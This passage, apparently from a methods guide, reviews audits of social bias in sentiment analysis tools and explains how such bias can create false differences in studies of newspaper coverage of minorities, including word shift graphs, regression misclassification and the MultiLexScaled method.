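Google's and Amazon's tools gave lower scores to sentences about queer women, and IBM's gave lower scores to sentences about binary transgender people. A single comparison of queer and non-queer people would have missed these differences. The word "transgender" did not change the scores from Google or Amazon, perhaps because their developers set the tools to ignore it. Google's and IBM's tools scored sentences about non-binary people higher than sentences about cisgender queer people. Amazon's rated sentences about non-binary people slightly less likely to be negative but also slightly less likely to be positive, so the ratings moved toward neutral rather than simply up or down.

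IBM's scores also varied between terms with almost the same meaning. Sentences with "homosexual" averaged −0.406, those with "same gender loving" −0.462 and those with "gay" −0.502. The gap between "homosexual" and "gay" is nearly three times the overall gap between queer and non-queer people. An audit's result therefore depends heavily on its list of terms. "Two-spirit" counts for far more in these averages than it would in most newspapers, where "gay" is much more common. To predict the error in a particular study, a researcher should weight each term by how often it appears in the articles.

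### Bengali tools that disagree with one another

Neither of these audits covers religion, which matters a great deal in research on media coverage. In *The "Colonial Impulse" of Natural Language Processing*, Das, Guha and colleagues (2024) tested sentiment tools for religious bias in Bengali, whose speakers include large Muslim and Hindu communities, mainly in Bangladesh and India. In November 2022 they searched two public software libraries and found 13 such tools that worked or that they could rebuild.

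The test sentences came from an existing collection of more than 50,000 pairs, most made from text in sources such as Wikipedia, classic literature and legal documents. Some sentences name a group directly, while others imply one through word choice. Bengali Hindus and Muslims commonly use different words for "elder sister", for example, and Bangladeshis and Indians use different words for "water".

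The scores did not follow the bell-shaped distribution that a t-test assumes, so Das and colleagues used a test based on the ranks of the differences. They also split the set of sentences into ten parts and repeated each test on every part. They called a tool biased only if it showed a significant difference in at least eight of the ten.

| Identity | Tools that favoured each group | Tools with no consistent difference |
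|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women 5, men 4 | 4 |
| Religion | Muslims 5, Hindus 4 | 4 |
| Nationality | Bangladeshis 10, Indians 2 | 1 |

A researcher comparing coverage of Hindus and Muslims could therefore find a skew in either direction, depending on the tool used. Of the 78 possible pairs of tools, all but about three gave significantly different average scores to identical sentences about the same group.

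A striking pair of sentences proves little about a tool as a whole. On a scale from 0 to 1, one tool scored "I talked to elder sister yesterday" at almost 0 with the word Hindus use for "elder sister" and at 0.99 with the word Muslims use. Across all the sentences, though, the same tool scored Muslims significantly lower than Hindus.

Das and colleagues also found that sentences naming a nationality scored lower than sentences that only implied it through dialect. This comparison is weaker because the two sets contain different sentences, so the lower scores could come from the subject matter. For example, a sentence that calls someone Bangladeshi may come from a report on politics or human rights, while one with a regional word for water may be about ice.

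They asked the tools' developers about their own gender, religion and nationality, and found no significant link between these and the direction of the tools' bias. But they had answers for only seven tools, far too few to rule out a link.

### Age and disability

In *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (2018), Díaz, Johnson and colleagues took 121 sentences from a blog community of older adults who write about ageing. They used 15 tools to score each sentence before and after replacing "old" with "young". The odds of a positive label rather than a neutral one were 66 percent higher for the "young" versions. Negative labels did not differ significantly, so the bias mostly shifted "old" sentences from positive to neutral. The advantage for "young" was much weaker in tools trained on labeled text than in lexicons.

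Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, also started from real text, taking 1,000 sentences from Reddit. They replaced "he" or "she" with 56 phrases for disabled people and scored the results with Google's 2018 sentiment model. They separated phrases that disability organizations recommend, such as "a person with depression", from those the organizations advise against, such as "an insane person". Even among the recommended phrases, several lowered the score.

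*Automated Ableism* (Venkit, Srinath and Wilson, 2023) tested four sentiment tools with ten templates, such as "I have a [group] friend". The terms tested included clinical terms such as "depression" and "hearing loss", everyday terms such as "blind" and "autistic", and five ordinary adjectives ("good", "new", "great", "big" and "high"). The table shows how much each set changed the score compared with similar sentences that had no such term. In the tools' usual output, scores run from −1 to 1.

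| Tool | Clinical terms | Everyday terms | Ordinary adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | −0.25 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| TextBlob | 0.00 | −0.21 | −0.04 |
| DistilBERT | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Google | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

VADER's large shift for clinical terms probably comes from words such as "loss" and "depression", which are negative in most contexts. TextBlob, a free programming library, showed a shift for everyday words instead. It scored "My neighbour is a tall person" at 0.00 and "My neighbour is a blind person" at −0.50.

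Venkit and colleagues concluded that all four tools are biased against disabled people, but the evidence for Google is thin. Clinical terms lowered its score by a statistically significant amount, but ordinary adjectives lowered it slightly more. The evidence was somewhat clearer when the researchers inserted the terms into real posts from Twitter and Reddit, where the average score was −0.09 for clinical terms and −0.03 for ordinary adjectives.

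Clinical terms also make it less safe to assume that both versions of a sentence express the same sentiment. Most people would consider it sad news that a friend has depression, so a slightly lower score may be reasonable. This argument is much weaker for "autistic" or "deaf", which many people use as plain descriptions of themselves.

### Languages other than English

In *Bias Beyond English* (2023), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues worked with native speakers to adapt the 2018 templates to Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German. Translation alone was not enough because Spanish adjectives, for example, must match the person's gender. They trained their own classifiers on Amazon product reviews, using the same amount and type of text for each language. Bias was generally greater in the other languages than in English, and it was often against men.

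They also compared simple classifiers that count words with classifiers built on a pre-trained language model. The simple ones were more biased overall and made more extreme errors. When a German sentence named a minority, the simple classifier sometimes changed the sentence's label from very positive to very negative. The pre-trained one made many smaller changes, some of which cancelled each other out.

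The German sentences usually don't name the majority nationality, so a test pair may contrast "him" with "the Turk". This is more natural than naming both nationalities, but the shift in sentiment score then combines the effect of "Turk" with the effect of naming any nationality. A third version with another nationality, such as "the Dane", would separate the two effects.

*Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (2023) used the same test sentences to compare classifiers trained in a single language with classifiers that apply what they learned in one language to another. According to the paper, such transfer can increase the bias.

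### More recent tests

Companies can replace the model behind a commercial service without renaming the service, so the scores that Ungless and colleagues published in 2023 may not match what Google, Amazon or IBM would return now. The study's test sentences are public, and a researcher who plans to use one of these services can rerun the test.

*BTC-SAM*, from September 2025, instead tests free models, 14 of them popular sentiment models and three of them small general language models. It uses sentence pairs that a language model wrote, as well as older test sets. A model fails a test case if it gives any two groups different labels or clearly different scores. For the newly written sentences, the average chance of failure was 5.8 percent for gender, 11.2 percent for race, 17.0 percent for religion and 17.2 percent for sexual orientation.

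The religion cases give a model more chances to fail than the gender cases, so these percentages don't show that religion is a worse problem. The gender cases compare one pair of groups, while the religion cases compare Christians, Jews, Muslims and Sikhs, which makes six pairs. The tests also count a failure the same way whichever group gets the lower score.

The differences between models are easier to interpret. On the 2018 gender templates, one model for tweets failed 1.3 percent of the cases, a model for financial tweets failed 24.6 percent, and the three small language models failed between 1.4 and 5.2 percent. Researchers can therefore avoid much of the problem by testing a few free models before choosing one.

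### Whether template sentences are too artificial

Template sentences such as "I made Latoya feel irritated" are unlike those in newspaper articles. They are short and express one idea each, and a tool may behave differently when it has more context.

The wording of the templates can also affect the outcome. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded seven of the 2018 templates to produce 40 versions that kept the original meaning. For example, "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion word]" became "[Person] is feeling [emotion word] due to the situation". They tested one classifier for gender bias on each version, and in 13 of the 40 cases the conclusion about bias differed from the original template's. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) reached consistent conclusions using a wider range of models and other ways of constructing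 test sets.

This is a strong argument against relying on a single template but a weaker one against the method, because the classifier still scored men significantly higher in 28 of the 40 reworded versions and women higher in only one. The other 11 showed no significant difference. In some of those, the gap between the scores may have shrunk only slightly, but enough to fall below the significance threshold. Averaged over many templates, the direction of this classifier's bias is fairly clear.

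Ungless and colleagues defend templates by arguing that natural texts differ in too many ways besides the identity term. People who call themselves "same gender loving" may also use different slang from people who call themselves "gay", so a difference in scores could come from the identity term or the slang. For rare terms, there may not be enough comparable text to test.

Inserting terms into real sentences, as Díaz and colleagues did, is a good compromise, but some sentences stop making sense. One of their examples, "Old age is worth waiting for", becomes absurd with "young". They discarded sentences with complicated grammar, but no simple rule can detect this kind of failure. Sentences written by a language model can go wrong too, as some of the religion pairs in *BTC-SAM* did.

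Where studies have tried both artificial and natural sentences, the results mostly agree. Díaz and colleagues repeated their analysis with 558 sentences of their own and got similar results. In *BTC-SAM*, gender cases failed 4.7 percent of the time with the 2018 templates and 5.8 percent with sentences about three times as long. Templates do not seem to exaggerate how often tools react to gender, but they can miss some reactions, because some models treated "he" and "she" alike in one sentence and differently after it was reworded.

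It is harder to know how far a template's result applies to a whole article. In the 2018 competition, the typical difference in scores between male and female versions was slightly larger in sentences without emotion words. Prabhakaran and colleagues similarly found that a toxicity classifier's scores moved less in comments that were already very toxic. An identity term seems to affect the score more when little else in the text does. News is often restrained in tone, which would make the effect larger, but the hundreds of other words in an article would dilute it. The best test for a newspaper study uses sentences or whole articles from the newspapers being studied.

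A substitution test can show that a tool is biased but not that it is fair, whatever sentences the test uses. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues warn that a tool may pass and still react to groups, subjects or phrasings that the test leaves out.

### What a first name tells a tool

Kiritchenko and Mohammad used first names to represent race. But names such as Shaniqua and Betsy may also suggest a person's class, age or region. A tool that scores Shaniqua lower may have learned to associate the name with poverty, and might also give a lower score to a white person's name that appears in similar contexts. Scores in Speer's test varied widely within each ethnic group, which is consistent with such associations.

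Names can also carry information that a tool should use. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that comparing someone to Gandhi is a compliment and comparing them to Hitler is not. This problem arises often with the names of politicians and celebrities but rarely with ordinary first names.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) used many names per group, which averages out the quirks of individual names. This doesn't remove the effect of class if most of the names for one group suggest the same class. To do that, a tester would need to choose names for each race that people associate with similar incomes and ages, which Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not do.

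This objection matters less when the test is meant only to detect distorted scores. If a tool lowers its score for the names Latoya and Jamel, newspaper articles about Black Americans that contain those names will score too low, whether the cause is the names' association with race or with class. The objection is more serious when someone uses the result to explain the bias or to predict how the tool treats other words. A tool's reaction to "Latoya" is weak evidence of its reaction to "Black", which has its own word vector and, in some lexicons, its own entry. Media researchers usually select articles by group terms rather than first names, so they should test those terms directly.

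### Whether the shifts are large enough to matter

A statistically significant shift may be consistent but small. For a given average shift and standard deviation, t grows with the square root of the number of pairs. With a standard deviation of 0.02, an average shift of 0.001 gives t = 0.6 over 144 pairs and t = 6 over 14,400. Since templates can produce any number of sentences, a tester can make almost any non-zero shift significant by adding more pairs. Splitting the data into tenths, as Das and colleagues did, guards against flukes, but each tenth still held more than a thousand pairs.

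Dividing a shift by the length of the tool's scale gives a better measure of its size. The table does this for some of the larger average shifts in the audits.

| Tool | Comparison | Shift | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 competition systems | Women and men, or names by race | Up to 0.03 | Up to 3% |
| Google | Queer women and queer men | 0.049 | 2.5% |
| IBM | Binary transgender and cisgender queer people | 0.065 | 3.3% |
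| TextBlob | Everyday disability terms and no term | 0.21 | 10.5% |
| VADER | Clinical disability terms and no term | 0.25 | 12.5% |

Most of these shifts are small. The two large ones come from tools that rely on word lists, and a few badly scored words could explain each one. A researcher can find such words by scoring the terms one at a time.

The bias also does not always run in the direction that common prejudices would suggest. Sentences with African American names and sentences about disabled or old people usually got lower scores. But sentences about women often scored higher than those about men, and in IBM's and Google's tools, sentences about queer people scored higher than those about others. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's results for men may reflect a stereotype, since the systems tended to rate situations involving men as more frightening. A researcher therefore cannot safely assume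 that a tool makes coverage of a minority look worse than it is, and so cannot treat a favourable result as a cautious estimate.

Even a shift of 2 or 3 percent can matter if the real differences in coverage are small. News articles rarely score near the ends of a sentiment scale, so two groups' average scores may differ by only a few percent of the scale's length. Kiritchenko and Mohammad add that their figures come from changing one word in a short sentence, whereas a longer text may mention a person's gender many times.

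A small shift in scores can also change many labels if many texts score close to the cutoff. In Prabhakaran and colleagues' test of a toxicity classifier, a typical comment's scores across different names had a standard deviation of only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet changing the name could flip the label of roughly 10 to 40 percent of the comments originally labeled toxic, depending on the cutoff.

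## How word-level bias becomes a false difference between groups

Studies of media coverage usually compare average scores over thousands of articles, and researchers often expect samples this large to even out a tool's mistakes. This works for mistakes that are as likely to raise a score as to lower it, but a shift in the same direction each time a newspaper names the group remains in the average.

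### What averaging removes and what it leaves

The measured tone of an article has three parts:

measured tone = true tone + shift + random error

True tone is the score the article would get from a tool that treated all group names as neutral. The shift is how much the article's identity terms raise or lower that score. Random error covers the tool's other mistakes, such as missed sarcasm, as long as they make scores too high about as often as too low.

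In an average over n articles, the typical size of the random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With 100 articles it is a tenth of its size in a single article, and with 10,000 it is a hundredth. The average shift stays the same however many articles the researcher adds. For two groups A and B and a large number of articles, this gives

measured gap ≈ true gap + (average shift for A − average shift for B)

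If the two average shifts differ, the tool has differential error. Suppose newspapers write about both groups in the same tone, but the tool lowers the scores of articles about A by 0.05 and doesn't change the scores of articles about B. The measured gap will be close to −0.05 whether the researcher has ten thousand articles or ten million.

Evidence that averages are reliable often comes from film reviews. Van der Veen and Bleich tested their averaged lexicons by drawing random sets of reviews, each all positive or all negative, and checking whether each set's average score had the right sign. They drew 1,000 sets of each size and repeated the procedure 1,000 times.

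| Reviews in a set | Sets with the right sign |
|---|---|
| 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 6 | 95% |
| 12 | 99% |
| 25 | 100% (rounded) |

The simulation shows how quickly random error averages out. It does not test for differential error, because it never compares reviews that name one group with reviews that name another.

It could hardly have detected such an error anyway. In van der Veen and Bleich's figures for each rating, positive reviews averaged about 0.55 standard deviations above zero and negative ones about 0.87 below. If the tool took 0.1 off the score of every review that names a certain group, positive reviews naming that group would still average 0.45, well above zero. If the scores of individual positive reviews have a standard deviation of about 0.8, which roughly fits the 76 percent in the table, the average of a set of 12 would have the right sign 97 percent of the time instead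 of 99. Sets of 25 would still be right more than 99 percent of the time, and sets of negative reviews would be right more often than before. Yet a researcher comparing this group with another would find a false gap of 0.1 at any sample size.

Reagan, Danforth and colleagues (2017), in *Sentiment analysis methods for understanding large-scale texts*, ran a similar test on six lexicons with 2,000 film reviews. The best lexicon needed 7 pooled reviews to reach 90 percent accuracy, and the worst needed 100. The paper suggests that about 10,000 words are enough for most lexicons. This rule of thumb also covers only random error, so a comparison based on 200 million words can still be biased.

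### The search word is in every article

To find coverage of a group, researchers usually search a newspaper archive for the group's name. Van der Veen and Bleich, for example, collected British articles containing any word built on "Islam", "Muslim" or "Moslem". They found 318,437 articles totaling more than 215 million words, or about 675 per article.

Every article in a collection built by keyword search contains at least one of the search words. A wrong sentiment entry for a group's search word therefore affects every article about that group and few about the other. Setting zero at the average of a reference corpus doesn't solve the problem. Only a small part of a broad sample of news mentions Muslims, so a wrong entry for "Muslim" hardly moves the zero point but shifts the score of every article about Muslims.

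Dodds, Harris and colleagues (2011), in *Temporal patterns of happiness and information in a global social network*, measured how much a search word's own rating can change the score of the tweets containing it. They collected 50 human ratings for each of 10,222 common words, on a scale from 1 (sad) to 9 (happy). For each keyword, they averaged the ratings of the words in tweets containing it and subtracted the average for all 4.6 billion tweets in their collection. They did this once without the keyword's own rating and once with it. The table shows 5 of their 100 keywords.

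| Keyword | Without the keyword's rating | With the keyword's rating |
|---|---|---|
| vegan | 0.315 | −0.015 |
| family | 0.251 | 0.716 |
| church | 0.131 | −0.016 |
| sex | −0.008 | 0.542 |
| woman | −0.115 | 0.202 |

Tweets containing "woman" looked happier than average because of the rating of "woman" itself, although their other words were less happy than those in the average tweet. For "church", the error was in the opposite direction.

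Dodds and colleagues averaged the ratings of the rated words, so a keyword lowers the score whenever its rating is below the average of the words around it. Because the average tweet scored about 6 on a scale where 5 is neutral, even a word that people find mildly pleasant can make tweets look sadder.

Including the keyword's rating barely changed the overall ranking of the 100 keywords (the two rankings correlated at 0.984). But the keywords ranged from "happy" and "Christmas" to "flu" and "Iraq", and the words around them differed enormously. The words around the names of two religious minorities differ much less, and the ratings of the names themselves could easily outweigh that difference. However, a tweet at that time had at most 140 characters, so one word made up a larger share of it than of a newspaper article.

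### How large the shift is

For a lexicon that divides by the total number of words, the shift from one entry is

shift = v × m / N

Here v is the valence of the group's name, m is the number of times the text mentions it, and N is the number of words in the text. If the name has a valence of −1, the score of a 600-word article that mentions it four times shifts by −4 / 600 = −0.0067. The score of a 25-word sentence that mentions it once shifts by −1 / 25 = −0.04, six times as much.

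Both figures are small, but so are most lexicon scores, since few words in a news article carry any valence. If the scores of ordinary articles have a standard deviation of 0.02, dividing the shifts by 0.02 expresses them in standard deviations. If a researcher averages eight lexicons, as van der Veen and Bleich do, and only one of them lists the name, the shift is about an eighth as large.

| Text | Shift in the raw score | In standard deviations | Averaged over eight lexicons |
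|---|---|---|---|
| Article, 4 mentions in 600 words | −0.0067 | −0.33 | −0.04 |
| Sentence, 1 mention in 25 words | −0.04 | −2.00 | −0.25 |

Dividing by eight slightly understates the shift. The lexicons' scores are not perfectly correlated, so their average varies less from article to article than any single lexicon's score. Van der Veen and Bleich therefore rescale the average to return its standard deviation to 1, which also enlarges the shift. If the scores from each pair of lexicons had a correlation of 0.5, the average would have a standard deviation of 0.75 before rescaling, and the article's shift would be −0.042 / 0.75 = −0.056.

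Each extra point in a reviewer's film rating out of ten raised van der Veen and Bleich's score by about 0.15 to 0.20, so a shift of −0.056 equals a drop of about a third of a point. That is far too little to explain why British articles mentioning Muslims score a standard deviation below the newspaper norm, but it is enough to create or hide a small gap between two minorities. If four of the eight lexicons listed the name with an equally strong negative valence, the shift would be −0.22, or more than one rating point.

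Sample size determines whether such a shift looks like a real difference between groups. With 500 articles about each group, the standard error of the gap is √(1/500 + 1/500) = 0.063, so a shift of −0.056 is less than one standard error from zero and can't be distinguished from sampling noise. With 50,000 articles about each group, the standard error is 0.0063, so the same shift is almost nine standard errors from zero, and the researcher would report a narrow confidence interval around a biased estimate.

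Headlines need extra care because one mention of the name in a ten-word headline shifts the raw score by −0.1. That is five standard deviations for a single lexicon and still about 0.6 standard deviations after averaging over eight lexicons. Van der Veen and Bleich designed their method for longer texts. When they tried it on short posts from a website for programmers, they had to count every score between −2 and 2 as neutral.

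### When the shift cancels out

The shift disappears from a comparison if it is equal on both sides. The best case is a study of one group over time. If newspapers use the same name equally often per word in both periods, each average contains the same shift s, and

(later tone + s) − (earlier tone + s) = later tone − earlier tone

A researcher can therefore learn something about change from a lexicon with a bad entry, even though the level of the scores is wrong. This works only if the wording stays constant, and the wording often changes.

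The names used for a group change over the decades. Suppose a lexicon scores "gay" at −1 and has no entry for "homosexual". If newspapers that use the older word four times per article gradually switch to the newer one, their coverage will seem to worsen by a third of a standard deviation, even though its tone hasn't changed. If the lexicon instead scored "homosexual" at −1 and had no entry for "gay", the coverage would seem to improve.

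The number of mentions can also change, most likely when a researcher is looking for a change in tone. After a terrorist attack, newspapers may discuss the attackers' religion at length. If the number of mentions in a 600-word article rises from four to eight, the shift doubles from −0.0067 to −0.0133, and the researcher will overestimate how much the attack worsened coverage. Article length has a similar effect. A tabloid that names the group four times in 300 words gets twice the shift of a broadsheet that names it four times in 600, so even a comparison of two newspapers' coverage of the same group can be distorted.

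In a comparison between groups, the shift cancels only if the two names have the same valence and appear equally often per word. Researchers can't assume this, since lexicons and classifiers treat some names very differently. It is safer to compare changes:

(A later − A earlier) − (B later − B earlier)

Each group's shift cancels within its own bracket, as long as the wording for each group stays constant. The result shows whether coverage of A changed more than coverage of B, but not which group had worse coverage to begin with.

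With trained classifiers and language models, the bias is less likely to cancel out, because how much a group's name shifts the score depends on the rest of the text. The shift tends to be largest when little else in the text affects the score. If coverage of a group becomes more emotional, the shift may therefore shrink, and the researcher will mistake part of the resulting change in score for a change in tone.

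### Groups that writers name and groups they leave unnamed

An entry for a group's name has no effect on an article that doesn't use the name, and writers name some groups far more readily than others. Ruhr University Bochum's *The Minority Dilemma in Media Reports* (2025) describes five studies of this habit with more than 900 participants. In one, Americans read an invented FBI press release about a crime and summarized it for a news article. The release listed the suspect's age, sex, height, clothing and country of origin. The suspect came from either the United States or one of ten countries with large immigrant groups in the United States, such as Mexico or India. Participants mentioned the origin more than three times as often if the suspect came from one of the ten countries. This was true whether or not the participants belonged to a minority.

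To test whether prejudice explained that result, the researchers repeated the study with lottery wins and scientific breakthroughs. Participants then mentioned a minority origin almost four times as often as a majority one. The psychologist Anna Schulte, who led the work, concludes that people mention what is distinctive, whether the news is good or bad. Because most news is bad, this habit still links minorities with bad news. The researchers call this the "minority dilemma". Six language models showed the same tendency more strongly when they summarized 1,000 negative and 1,000 positive scenarios. If newspapers use such models to draft reports, the imbalance could grow.

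The effect on a measured average is less obvious than the effect on readers. Suppose newspapers publish 700 negative and 300 positive stories about members of a majority group, and the same numbers about members of a minority group. They name the majority in 20 percent of both the negative and the positive stories about its members. They name the minority three times as often in negative stories (60 percent) and four times as often in positive ones (80 percent). A search for each group's name then finds the following.

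| Group | Negative stories found | Positive stories found | Share negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 140 | 60 | 70% |
| Minority | 420 | 240 | 64% |

Readers see three times as many negative stories that name the minority, but the average tone of the minority's stories is slightly better. Selective naming of this kind distorts a count of negative articles but doesn't necessarily distort average tone.

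Average sentiment scores can mislead if writers name the majority group only in certain kinds of story. The word "Christian" may appear mostly in articles about churches, holidays and charities, and rarely in reports of burglaries by Christians. If reports of burglaries by Muslims do mention religion, a search for "Muslim" will find them, but a search for "Christian" will miss most reports of burglaries by Christians. The averages will then differ even if the sentiment tool is perfect and newspapers describe every burglar in the same words. The experiments don't measure how common this is, because they used invented reports and varied country of origin, not religion.

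Selective naming creates differential error even in a tool that scores both groups' names equally. Suppose both names have a valence of −1, and a researcher collects all crime reports, however they describe the suspect. The group is named in 60% of reports about minority suspects and 20% of reports about majority suspects. If each of those reports uses the name four times in 600 words, the average shift is 0.6 × −0.0067 = −0.0040 for the minority and 0.2 × −0.0067 = −0.0013 for the majority. A substitution test would find no bias in this lexicon, since swapping one name for the other never changes a score. The comparison is still biased because most reports about majority suspects don't name their group.

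### Finding the words behind a gap

Researchers who use a lexicon can check how much of a gap comes from a group's name. A lexicon score is a sum over words, so the gap between two collections of text is a sum as well, with one term for each word:

contribution of a word = (share of words in A − share of words in B) × (valence − reference)

A word's share is the number of times it appears divided by the total number of words in the collection. The reference is the valence that separates positive from negative words, often the middle of the scale. Changing the reference changes how the gap is divided among the words, but not the total gap. The shares in each collection add up to 1, so the reference cancels out of the sum.

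A word shift graph is a bar chart of these contributions, with the largest at the top. A word can lower A's score by being negative and more common in A, or by being positive and less common in A, and the graph uses different colours for the two cases. Here is an invented example with a reference of zero and a three-word lexicon.

| Word | Valence | Per 1,000 words about Muslims | Per 1,000 words about Christians | Contribution to the gap |
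|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | −1 | 6.7 | 0.1 | −0.0066 |
| attack | −2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.0020 |
| festival | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.0010 |

The total gap is −0.0096, and more than two thirds of it comes from the word "Muslim". Without that entry the gap is −0.0030, which reflects what the articles are about.

Reagan and colleagues used word shift graphs to compare the 24 sections of *The New York Times*. Four of their six lexicons ranked the Society section, which covers weddings and graduations, as the happiest. Hu and Liu's opinion lexicon ranked it 11th, and the MPQA lexicon ranked it 18th. In the MPQA graph, the entry "mar*", where the asterisk stands for any ending, contributed most to the section's low score. The entry is negative, presumably because of the verb "to mar", but it matched 1,211 different words, including "married" (36,750 uses) and "marriage" (5,977 uses). MPQA therefore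 counted ordinary words in wedding announcements as negative.

Removing "mar*" and four other faulty entries raised the section only to 15th place, so a graph does not guarantee an easy repair. Hu and Liu's list was easier to repair. The program had counted the title "Miss" as the negative verb "miss". After Reagan and colleagues removed that entry and "vice", the section rose from 11th place to 2nd.

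Four lexicons ranked the section first, and they agree partly because they all score family words as positive. "Father" was among the top words in the graphs for three of them, and "mother" and "bride" were near the top in one. A researcher who wants to know how warmly the newspaper writes about people, rather than how often it writes about weddings, would have to discount much of that agreement.

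*Generalized Word Shift Graphs* (Gallagher, Frank and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that resembles the problem with search words. In 25 American cities, tweets sent from inside parks scored 0.12 points happier than tweets sent from elsewhere. But the word "park" was one of the main contributors to this gap, and people often write it just to say where they are. Leaving out "park", "beach", "zoo", "museum", "music" and "festival" reduced the gap to 0.10, so most of it was not due to these six words.

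Gallagher and colleagues acknowledge reasonable arguments for and against removing each of these words. One reason to keep them is that a concert in the park may really make people happier. A graph shows how much a word contributes, but the researcher has to judge whether it should. That decision is easier for a group's name than for "festival", because naming a group does not make an article more positive or negative.

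They also extended the method to words whose valence differs between the two collections. This adds a second term to each word's contribution:

½ × (share in A + share in B) × (valence in A − valence in B)

One comparison of speeches by Presidents Lyndon Johnson and George W. Bush used a lexicon fitted to the language of the 1960s and another fitted to that of the 2000s. "Nation", for example, had more negative associations in the later lexicon. In a study of minorities over several decades, the same method would separate changes in how often newspapers name a group from changes in the valence of the name. The changes in valence may themselves reflect each decade's news coverage.

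Word shift graphs can leave out words that make small contributions. In another comparison of the two presidents' speeches that used a single lexicon, the top fifty words accounted for only a little more than a quarter of the variation. A researcher should look up the contribution of every identity term and kinship word, even if none appears on the chart. The method also works only for scores that are weighted averages of word scores, so it cannot be used with language models or most classifiers. Reagan and colleagues call it indefensible to use a lexicon without looking at how individual words contribute.

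### False results in regressions

Many studies put sentiment scores into a regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while holding others constant. A simple version for newspaper coverage is

measured tone = b₀ + b₁ × (1 if the article is about group A, 0 if about group B) + b₂ × (length of article) + error

The researcher reads b₁ as the difference in tone between coverage of the two groups. If the tool shifts the scores of the two groups' articles by different amounts, the estimate of b₁ approaches the true difference plus the difference in shifts. Controlling for newspaper, year or subject does not generally fix this, because a report on Muslims contains the word "Muslim" in every newspaper and every year.

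Labels such as "negative" and "not negative" can produce the same problem. Suppose 30 percent of the articles about each group are truly negative, and a classifier catches 90 percent of them. It also wrongly labels some of the other articles as negative, 20 percent of them for group A and 10 percent for group B. The measured shares of negative articles are

group A: 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.41

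group B: 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.34

This is a false gap of 7 percentage points from a classifier that is right about 87 percent of the time.

If the classifier's errors were the same for both groups, they would shrink the gap between the groups but not create one. With 10 percent errors in each direction, for example, true shares of 40 and 30 percent would become 42 and 34 percent. Many researchers believe that such errors can only make their results more cautious, but *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) points out that this holds only in simple cases. In a regression with several factors, even random errors can make an effect look larger than it is, and errors that depend on one of the factors can push a result in any direction.

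The evidence comes from 448,000 reader comments from independent news sites. People had labeled each one for toxicity and for whether it disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. Perspective, a toxicity classifier, then labeled the same comments. It agreed with the human labels 92 percent of the time, but it wrongly flagged comments more often if they disclosed an identity. The correlation between disclosure and these errors was only 0.12.

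Even so, the errors changed the conclusions. TeBlunthuis and colleagues studied how a comment's toxicity depends on its number of likes and on whether it disclosed an identity. With Perspective's labels, comments with more likes were slightly less toxic. With the human labels, they detected no relationship. The false result concerned likes, although the errors were linked mainly to identity. A regression estimates all its effects together, so a tool's bias toward a group can also distort findings that seem unrelated to the group.

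The example concerns toxicity in comments, so the size of the effect does not carry over to sentiment in news. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also ran simulations on data they had generated, so they knew the right answers. When a classifier with 73 percent accuracy measured the outcome, and its errors had a correlation of just 0.1 with one of the factors, the estimates were badly wrong. A study that uses a classifier to test whether newspapers cover one group more negatively than another is in the same situation.

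Other studies treat tone as a possible cause, such as when they ask whether negative coverage makes readers more hostile to a minority. TeBlunthuis and colleagues simulated this kind of study with a classifier that was 74 percent accurate and whose errors depended on the outcome. The estimated effect had the opposite sign from the true one, as if researchers found that negative coverage makes readers less hostile when it actually makes them more hostile.

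A tool with high overall accuracy can therefore still produce a false difference between groups. To check for this, a researcher has to compare the tool's labels with human labels separately for each group, and can then use the human labels to correct the estimate. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that used trained classifiers on text. Of these, 85 percent reported how well the classifier performed, and 19 percent mentioned that it mislabeled some texts. Only one study corrected its results for the errors.

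## What large studies of newspaper coverage of minorities found

The largest body of research on how newspapers portray minorities comes from Erik Bleich and Maurits van der Veen, political scientists at American universities. Since 2018, they and their colleagues have scored the tone of more than a million articles. They found that coverage of Muslims is far more negative than coverage of any other group they studied.

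The researchers searched for articles containing group names and scored them with sentiment lexicons, so lexicon entries for those names could have caused part of any difference between groups. The published figures can be used to estimate how large that part is.

### How MultiLexScaled works

As van der Veen explains in *MultiLexScaled* (2021), the tool averages existing lexicons instead of adding another one. It scores an article in four steps:

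1. For each of eight lexicons, the program adds up the valences of the article's words and divides by the total number of words. It adjusts a valence if a modifier such as "not" or "very" comes just before the word.
2. It subtracts the average score that this lexicon gives the reference corpus and divides by the standard deviation there.
3. It averages the eight results.
4. It divides that average by its own standard deviation in the reference corpus, so that the final scores also have a standard deviation of 1.

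In symbols, with s for a raw score, μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation in the reference corpus, and σ_avg for the standard deviation of the eight-lexicon average:

z = (s − μ) / σ for each lexicon

score = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z₈) / (8 × σ_avg)

Van der Veen and Bleich draw on eight lexicons: Hu and Liu's opinion lexicon, MPQA, the NRC lexicon, SentiWordNet, Lexicoder, labMT (the happiness ratings of Dodds and colleagues), SO-CAL (designed for reviews), and a list from a company that sells text analysis software.

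Bleich and van der Veen (2018), in *Media portrayals of Muslims*, found only 331 words that appeared with the same sign in all eight of their lexicons, although each lexicon has thousands of entries. An odd entry will therefore often be in only one or two lexicons, so averaging across lexicons reduces its effect.

News databases don't allow random sampling, so the researchers had to build a reference corpus another way. For the American studies, they searched for 17 words that their lexicons treat as neutral, such as "boot", "throat" and "fourth" (Bleich, Callison and colleagues, 2018, *The good, the bad, and the ugly*). The search found 48,135 articles on all kinds of subjects. If this corpus were slightly unrepresentative, the zero point would be off by the same amount for every group.

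### Muslims, Jews, Hindus and Catholics in American newspapers

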